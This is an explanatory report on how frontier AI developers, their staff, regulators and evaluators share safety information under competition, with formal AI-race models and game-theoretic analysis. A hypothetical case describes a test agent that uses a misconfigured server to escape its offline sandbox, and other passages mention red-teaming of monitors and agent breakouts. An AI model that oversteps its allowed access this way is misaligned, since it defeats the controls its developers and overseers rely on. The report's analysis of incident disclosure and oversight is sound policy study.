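# Trust and information flow between AI developers, their staff and governments under competitive pressure

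## Who the parties are and what each needs to know

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They usually learn about the dangers of a new system before anyone else because they run it before any customer can. An engineer who finds a danger has to tell a manager, the company may have to tell a regulator, and a rival with the same problem would benefit from a warning. People at each step can have reasons to keep quiet, and competition between the companies strengthens most of those reasons.

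The parties are the rival developers, their staff, governments, and outside evaluators. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practice.

### What each party knows

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers often cannot see this information. Developers also know about models they have not released, lapses in their own security and what their models do inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would want to learn about this internal use: how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of their changes to the training process an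 expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model past the company's own monitors.

Internal use of an AI system is harder for outsiders to see than a product on sale. Users complain about a product, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a system running only inside the company produces none of this information. It may also be riskier, because companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal system can have access to code and servers that no customer's system would get.

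Rival developers have the same kind of knowledge about their own systems but know little about each other's. A developer may not know that a competitor has started training a stronger model, or that the competitor's safeguards failed the same test its own did.

Staff know some things that have not reached their managers, and others that managers know but have not acted on. Different staff members hold different parts of this knowledge. The person who reads the server logs may not know the relevant law, and the company's lawyer has probably never opened a log.

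Outside evaluators know how to test models, and those that work with several companies can compare them, but they see only what the developer lets them see. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI expects the companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate time before a release, with at least twenty business days recommended, and access to versions with few guardrails where security allows.

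Governments know which company they are investigating, how strictly they will read a new rule, and whether they will treat a voluntary admission as help or as evidence. They may also know about attackers and about weaknesses that their testers have found. Companies would like to know all of this before they decide what information to volunteer.

### The public bodies and the evaluators

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the US Commerce Department. The government has renamed it CAISSI, and the official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for capabilities that may threaten national security. It has $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), about one-eighth of its British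 counterpart's budget.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests the most powerful models before release, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes its work.
- The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and receives the serious-incident reports that the Code of Practice requires.
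- The California Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives a similar role to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.
- METR is an independent evaluator that has examined safety practice at Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Apollo Research tests whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions.
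- Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, including during training runs.

The last four all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For some of their work under these agreements, they serve as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

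### Trust and verification

Trust means relying on another party to do what it says when it could gain by not doing so and you cannot fully check. Verification means checking a party's claim against evidence that does not depend on that party's word.

Anthropic has systems that watch for bad behaviour by its internal AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A regulator who acts on the company's assurance that the monitoring works is trusting Anthropic. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of these monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recount. This was verification, because he found the vulnerabilities through his own attacks. It still required some trust, because Anthropic had to let him in and he did not test the rest.

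*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the tobacco industry to argue that publishing more information is not enough and that somebody independent has to check it. The manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns told people that the science was uncertain. Disclosure still has some value before anyone checks it, because outsiders can compare a company's later conduct with the claims it put on record. This is part of the case that Charnock and colleagues make for disclosure.

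### Why competition makes silence attractive

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something that matters to another party's decision and the other doesn't. A regulator dealing with a frontier developer lacks information in this way, and the law can make the problem worse. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials may need to know how powerful an internal system is before they can show that a law covers it, but can demand that information only once the law covers it. American nuclear plants, by comparison, have on-site government inspectors with live monitoring data.

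A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain if all contributed to something, but each has a reason to leave the contributing to others. For example, if every developer published reports of its near-accidents, all could avoid repeating the same mistakes. But a developer that publishes alone faces bad press and official questions, while its rivals learn from its mistakes without facing either. Bommasani and colleagues see a related problem in the history of fossil fuels, where many separate decisions together caused the harm and energy companies played down warming that their own scientists had predicted.

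Moving fast brings a developer revenue and attracts researchers who want to work on the strongest models. Openness can put both at risk. If a company describes how it uses its models, a rival may learn how to copy the method, and if it admits that agents run for days with little supervision, it may draw a regulator's scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues add that disclosure can speed up the race, because a rival that learns of a large shift of computing power towards internal research may feel compelled to match it. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to study when such knowledge makes developers more or less careful.

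They propose publishing short summaries and giving the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would protect most trade secrets, but they concede that it cannot remove the risk that a regulator dislikes what it reads, which may be what worries the company. Summaries also have the weakness that Kwon and Casper find in the California and New York laws, where officials receive the company's account of its risks without the test data behind it.

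Competition also affects the other parties. Staff who slow down a release may damage their careers, and evaluators need the company to invite them back. Governments want their own industries to win. CAISI's official duties include securing American dominance of international standards. The Trump administration also asked developers not to give UK AISI new models before release. It later reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

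### The main flows

| Flow | What should pass along it | Who may block it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Rival to rival | Warnings about shared flaws and failed safeguards | Executives, to protect methods and hide progress; lawyers, because competition law limits what rivals may coordinate |
| Staff to management | Failed tests, unexplained alerts, doubts about a release | Managers with a deadline; the employee, out of fear for a job or a reputation |
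| Staff to government | Evidence of danger or law-breaking that managers have not dealt with | The employer, through confidentiality terms or the threat of dismissal; the employee, who may be unsure of legal protection |
| Company to evaluator | Unreleased models, logs, test results, internal documents | The company, which sets the terms of access and worries about leaks |
| Company to government | Safety incidents, risk assessments, facts about internal use | Executives and lawyers, who fear penalties or new rules; another government, for reasons of national advantage |
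| Government to company | Enforcement plans, the use officials will make of a report, warnings about attackers and flaws | Officials, to protect an investigation or a secret |

Competition law is an obstacle to coordination between rival developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports. He worried that leading companies would use the exemption to keep others out.

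Information can also usefully flow both ways. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI non-public versions of their safety filters. The government testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

### One escaped agent, followed through every flow

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer in California is testing an agent in an environment that should have no internet connection. The agent finds a misconfigured server, uses it to reach the internet, downloads a file that helps with its task and continues. Nobody told it to do this. The agent gets a high score on the test, and nobody is harmed.

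Two days later an infrastructure engineer, Ines, notices the traffic in a log. She could close the hole in ten minutes and say nothing, but she writes to her team lead, who has to decide whether a faulty server or the agent caused it. If he blames the server, the matter probably ends with a repair ticket. If he takes it to the head of safety, she has to raise it with the executives a week before a planned release. SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, but Ines may not be covered, because the requirement applies only to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

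The executives ask a lawyer whether they have to tell the government. Under guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026, the event looks like a control incident, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. That guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 is binding and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Kodama and Chen, its categories mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe. One covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, but the lawyer can argue that this agent deceived nobody and only used access that had been left open. The EU's Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and one downloaded file may not qualify.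 The company could therefore decide in good faith that it doesn't have to report the event. The escape might still appear as a line in the quarterly summary of internal risks that goes to the Office of Emergency Services, without the log.

An outside evaluator arrives the following month to study the company's monitoring. It will learn of the escape if the company hands over that night's records or somebody mentions it in an interview. If the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, it may need permission to tell anyone else.

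The executives do not warn a competitor that uses the same server software. A two-line warning could prevent a second escape, but the competitor would also learn from it how capable the new agent is.

Ines could go to the authorities herself. SB 53 protects risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but a single download is weak evidence of that. She might have a stronger case based on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. If the company promised isolated test environments there, it may have broken that promise, which would violate SB 53. California protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be such a violation. To make this case, Ines would need to know the framework and the statute as well as her logs.

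The government may already have known about the server flaw from an incident elsewhere. A warning would have prevented the escape, and a clear statement of how officials treat voluntary reports might have changed the lawyer's advice. But if the earlier incident is under investigation, officials may feel unable to discuss it.

The regulator hears through the ordinary route only if five people choose to pass the news on: Ines, her team lead, the head of safety, the lawyer and the chief executive. If each does so four times in five, independently of the others, the regulator learns of about a third of such events (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the choices affect each other, since one executive known to dislike bad news can silence everyone below. A second, independent route that works one time in four would raise the regulator's chance of hearing to about half. That route could be a whistleblower,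 an evaluator free to report, or the owner of a website that the agent reached. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that companies disclosed some agent breakouts only after independent researchers had found them.

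## How knowledge of a rival's progress affects safety

Developers learn about each other's progress from product launches, published test scores and any warnings they exchange. In the best-known early model of an AI race, everyone is safest when no developer knows how capable any developer is, including itself. In later models, the effect of this knowledge depends on how close the rivals are, how much each minds losing, and how much of the outcome is luck.

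### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers its score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

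A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e is called enmity, and it measures how much worse a rival's safe win is for a team than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, as long as they win safely. At e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by doing this, but if μ is 2, a team may be so far ahead that the others cannot catch it even if they drop all their precautions.

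Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this in three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows every team's.

### From ignorance to openness

Without information, all teams face the same problem, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

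1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. With two teams, the cut lets it overtake a rival whose capability exceeds its own by less than ε, and the rival falls in that narrow band with probability ε/μ. The expression is the same for any number of teams.
2. Winning has an expected payoff of s, while a rival's win has an expected payoff of s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut brings a gain of ε × se/μ.
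3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The cut therefore costs ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives **s = μ/(en)**, or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). More teams and more enmity both raise it.

A team that knows its own capability x, but nobody else's, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they have little other chance of winning. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is:

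- 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ is higher

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by dropping just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader settles at s = Δ/e, or at full safety if the gap is larger than e. The risk of disaster is:

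- 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e
- 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ is higher

The percentages in this table are arithmetic from those formulas for two teams.

| μ | Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest state in every row. Armstrong and colleagues class their result as an information hazard, which is true information that can cause harm when it spreads.

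The order of the other two columns changes with μ. When μ is high, secrecy is safer than openness. If capabilities are private, a team takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. At enmity 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33% to 8% when capabilities are private, but only from 42% to 23% when they are public (arithmetic).

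When μ is low, openness can be safer than secrecy, provided enmity (e) is below its maximum. A leader that sees the gap Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles its safety. In a two-team race, a team that knows only its own strength x chooses x/(1 + e), and the same halving raises its safety by just a third. The leader in the open race only has to deter one known rival from trying to overtake it, which is easier when that rival is less hostile. A team that doesn't know its rival's strength has another reason to hurry, even when enmity is small, because a weaker and more reckless team may win if it slows down. Calculating from these formulas, with two teams and enmity of 0.5, openness remains safer until μ reaches about 1.67.

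Additional competitors usually raise the risk. With enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the same formulas give the three risks as 0%, 33% and 42% for two teams, and 60%, 67% and 67% for five. The one exception is when capabilities are private and μ is high. A larger field then lowers the risk because it makes a weak winner less likely.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case in their model was close to reality, since research groups knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI was to build. This no longer describes the frontier developers, which test their own models throughout development. They mostly choose between keeping their capability private and making it public, and the 2013 model gives no single answer on which is safer.

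### When luck decides part of the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state A wins with probability

exp(m·k_A) / [exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)].

Economists call such a formula a contest function. Here m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows the race approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues described. Under this formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. Decisiveness is probably low when researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high when they are improving a known one.

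Learning a rival's position can lower or raise risk. When two states discover a wide gap between them, they compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. They cut safety sharply if they find they are nearly level, because a small advantage could settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this second effect outweighs the first only when m is high. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

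Decisiveness matters so much because it strongly affects how much safety level rivals choose. A calculation from the model's payoffs shows that two states that know they are level each choose safety of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. With enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and 1 at m = 2, so a little more luck in the race makes level rivals much more careful. States with private information respond less to a change in decisiveness, because each expects a wider gap and so expects a small change in performance to matter less.

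In the main example, however, the risks with private and public capabilities are close. At very high m, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply, and with these settings they give a risk of about 49% in both cases. The example is better evidence that the order of the two risks can reverse than that openness greatly increases risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A truthful disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But accurate information can also speed up a race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the Americans revived a delayed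 programme and launched their own satellite four months later.

These cases illustrate the two effects, but they are weak tests of the model. The authors chose them to fit it, and the cases mostly document speed and spending, whereas the model is about accidents. The missile case also depended on a false belief, while the model assumes that each side judges the odds correctly.

### Laggards that gamble

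In the models described so far, each team chooses only once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it may move up a level by chance. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands well. At level 3 it can deploy without risk of disaster.

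A state that has fallen behind waits if it doesn't much mind losing or if its technology is too weak to win. But if it hates to lose and still has a fair chance of winning with its weaker technology, it deploys at once, before it has learned how to do so safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner.

According to the draft, a gap between two states is more dangerous than a tie when their enmity, multiplied by the chance that the weaker technology ends the race, is above a certain threshold. The world is then safer if the laggard catches up. In one worked example, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11% risk of disaster at each attempt. Once it has caught up, it can deploy equally powerful technology that it understands better, at a risk of 1%. Below the threshold a tie is more dangerous, and when the product is very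 low neither state takes any risk.

This seems to contradict the earlier models, in which close races are more dangerous. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether waiting can make a team safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it can't, so evenly matched rivals keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until one wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, teams learn by waiting, and evenly matched rivals can each hope to win later with a safer product. Which model fits AI better depends on whether developers expect a few more months of work to make a dangerous system much safer, and expect to still be in the race by then.

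### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning most. Two developers race over a series of rounds. Safe development costs money and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed v, but a developer that always uses it loses everything with probability p.

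In a short race, developers' payoffs come almost entirely from the final prize. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers split it sooner, which multiplies its value per round by v, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. The developers as a group therefore do better with safety when p is greater than 1 − 1/v. Safety spreads through the population only when p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

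If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, all developers prefer speed, and above 78% they choose safety without outside pressure. Between the two, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, yet they drift towards unsafe development. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in this middle zone, but they count only the developers' own payoffs. If accidents also hurt people outside the race, society would want safety at some risks below 33%.

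The model also includes developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. To do this, a developer has to know whether its rival is skipping safety work, not just how capable the rival is. In a short race, including this copying strategy doesn't change the thresholds. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, copying does better against unsafe rivals than always acting safely, as long as outsiders rarely catch unsafe conduct. Under those conditions, knowledge of a rival's conduct can partly substitute for regulation.

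Han and colleagues assume that every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks instead. Giving every developer the same number of connections changed little, but unsafe play fell across almost the whole range of settings when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The simulations had at least 100 developers, so the results may apply better to the wider AI industry than to the handful of companies at the frontier.

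### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 people online, in two waves between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one rival.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move advanced the player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

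A player who won or tied could lose all earnings from the race if they had made unsafe moves. The chance of this was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Each player could see the other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses in May 2024. They expected players to be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and expected a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap.

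The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in the group with this cap, at 64.0%, and its difference from each of the other two groups was just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049 for both). One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the group averages are clear.

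Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The table compares the results of their fullest regression with those of their preregistered model. The coefficients are changes in log-odds, so a positive number means unsafe moves were more likely.

| Predictor of an unsafe move | Fullest exploratory regression | Registered model |
|---|---|---|
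| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step further ahead, after both played safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 (p between 0.05 and 0.1) | not included |

The first coefficient means that a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to 65%. The second means that being one step behind, after a round in which both players had played safe, would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to 57%.

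The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is stronger than the evidence for an effect of falling behind. The rival's last move is significant in all four exploratory regressions that include it, although it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold in the registered model. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient on position is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). This coefficient also applies only after both players have been safe. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates add up to +0.17, so those who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. The coefficient is also positive in the simpler regressions, which assume that position has the same effect on everybody.

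These results are exploratory, so they can suggest hypotheses to test but can't confirm them. Researchers who search the same data in several ways will find some patterns by chance, and a result with a p-value of 0.048 often disappears in a new sample. The coefficients also don't establish cause. Each move depends on both players' earlier moves, so a player may seem to copy a rival when both are responding to the same earlier rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits.

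Every player had a rival and saw the rival's position, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a rival's position makes people less careful. The theoretical models make that comparison. A follow-up could hide the rival's position from half the pairs. The stakes were also a few pounds, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it.

The researchers later built an evolutionary model of the game. In this model, always playing unsafe is the most successful strategy under the 10% cap. Under the 60% cap, the most successful strategy is to start with an unsafe move and then copy the rival, and under the 90% cap it is to start with a safe move and then copy. The model fits the data best with a lot of randomness, where strategies that earn more spread only slightly faster. It is consistent with what the players did but explains only part of it.

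### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford have a single prize, whereas frontier developers sell one AI system after another. A company that comes second can still earn money and try again months later, so it loses less than the loser does in the race models. This has the same effect as lower enmity, which increases safety in all of those models. The benefit disappears if executives believe that one breakthrough will put the winner permanently ahead, so their beliefs about the prize may affect safety more than the actual prize does.

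An AI company that is losing the race can still have an accident, but in the basic models only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's safety also counts. Each side then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and chooses less safety, so the basic models are too optimistic on this point. If both sides' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side has information, safety falls by up to 45% (arithmetic).

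Safety work doesn't always slow AI developers down. An agent that ignores its instructions is dangerous and also a poor product, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it. The score c − s, which assumes that more safety always means less speed, fits the precautions that customers don't notice, such as another month of testing or a decision to leave a model unreleased, and competition threatens these most.

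The models also deal with information about capability, but developers could instead share information about safety methods. If every team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues learns a technique that halves the speed cost of safety, the effect is mathematically the same as doubling μ. With two teams, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, doubling μ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the risk of disaster from 83% to 67% (calculated from the model). The information hazard in their paper is therefore no argument against publishing safety research.

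Stafford and colleagues give a reason for caution about such research. Making a technology somewhat safer may lead states that had been holding it back to use it. In one example with low enmity, both rivals deploy their most powerful version as soon as the risk of each attempt falls below about 17%. When the risk is above 20%, neither does. A safety advance that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. They call this risk compensation, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits to cases where competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Shared safety methods offer more benefit and less risk to companies that would release their best model anyway.

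Finally, rivals in the public-information models know each other's strength exactly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out, however, that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two rivals may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Each might then think it is just behind, the position most likely to make it hurry.

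### Publishing a benchmark lead

Developers commonly announce a new AI model with a list of the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) on which it leads. In models of AI competition, the effect of such an announcement on safety depends mainly on the size of the lead. If the lead is small, the runner-up learns that it can win by going a little faster, which is the worst news for safety if both companies think the race is decisive. If the lead is very large, a rival may stop competing on that product. If the lead is somewhere in between, a capable and desperate rival could gamble to catch up.

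Companies also choose what to announce, whereas in these models what each company knows about its rivals is set by assumption. A company usually publishes the tests on which it does well. Its rivals know this, so they may discount the results or take silence about a test as a sign of weakness. Exaggerating a lead could provoke a competitor into a rush that the truth would not have caused, as Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about his missiles did.

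Announcements can also affect how strongly rivals believe that extra effort will decide who wins the race. A steady series of record scores suggests that more effort reliably produces more capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast and certain progress can raise risk, because competitors who believe it have more reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Publishing a score with its margin of error, and with the results of tests on which the model did worse, would give rivals less reason to think that a little more effort will win the race.

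A company can avoid informing its rivals by giving its results only to a government tester such as CAISI or UK AISI. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which are among the ways to reduce enmity. Secrecy also leaves rivals guessing about the company's progress, and when capabilities are private, a rival that believes it is weak takes the largest risks.

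## Whether rival developers can agree to hold back

In most models of an AI race, teams choose their own level of safety and never negotiate. Real developers can talk to each other, and in 2026 several chief executives said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Whether they can agree depends on how much each developer would gain by racing while the others hold back, and on how confident each is that the others would keep to the agreement.

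### A game of trust

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back. Holding back means taking more time for safety before training or releasing a stronger model. Each number is the value a developer places on an outcome.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

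This is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. A developer's payoff drops from 4 to 3 if it starts racing while the other holds back, and from 2 to 0 if it stops racing while the other continues. Holding back together and racing together are therefore both stable, although both developers prefer holding back together.

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back.

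- If A holds back, it expects 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p.
- If A races, it expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back, it expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B makes the same calculation about A. Two developers that would both have kept an agreement can end up racing because each doubted the other.

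Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. A expects 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p from racing, so holding back is better only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This happens once racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, which is worth 4 in this example.

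Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, meetings and public promises will not be enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. If the developers are instead in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, good evidence of each other's intentions could be enough. Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, and a company that intends to race has a strong incentive to claim that it would rather hold back.

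Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find both situations in a model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would harm them little compared with losing, and both pause if they think the harm would be very great. In between, they may be in an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races for a chance to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause possible even when the states expect less harm from a catastrophe.

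The preprint also argues that this perceived cost is rising, but it relies largely on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China believe. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

### What lowers the need for trust

Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, which corresponds to a higher p. The others are changes to the payoffs:

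- shared upside: both gain more if both hold back
- low exposure: a company loses less if it holds back alone
- low advantage: a company gains less if it races alone
- shared downside: both do worse if both race

In the first game, improving any one of these payoffs by one point reduces the trust needed from 2/3 to 1/2. This table shows the effect of two-point changes, calculated the same way.

| Change | Trust needed if racing alone pays 3 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 5 |
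|---|---|---|
| None | above 67% | no amount is enough |
| Shared upside: both hold back, 4 → 6 | above 40% | above 67% |
| Low exposure: hold back alone, 0 → 2 | anything above 0% | no amount is enough |
| Low advantage: race alone, 2 points less | above 40% | above 67% |
| Shared downside: both race, 2 → 0 | anything above 0% | no amount is enough |

In the assurance game, lower exposure and a larger shared downside help most, because a developer then loses nothing by holding back even if its rival races. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither helps on its own, because a developer that is sure its rival will hold back still prefers the payoff of 5 from racing to the 4 from mutual restraint. Only a smaller gain from racing alone or a larger gain from mutual restraint can change that preference.

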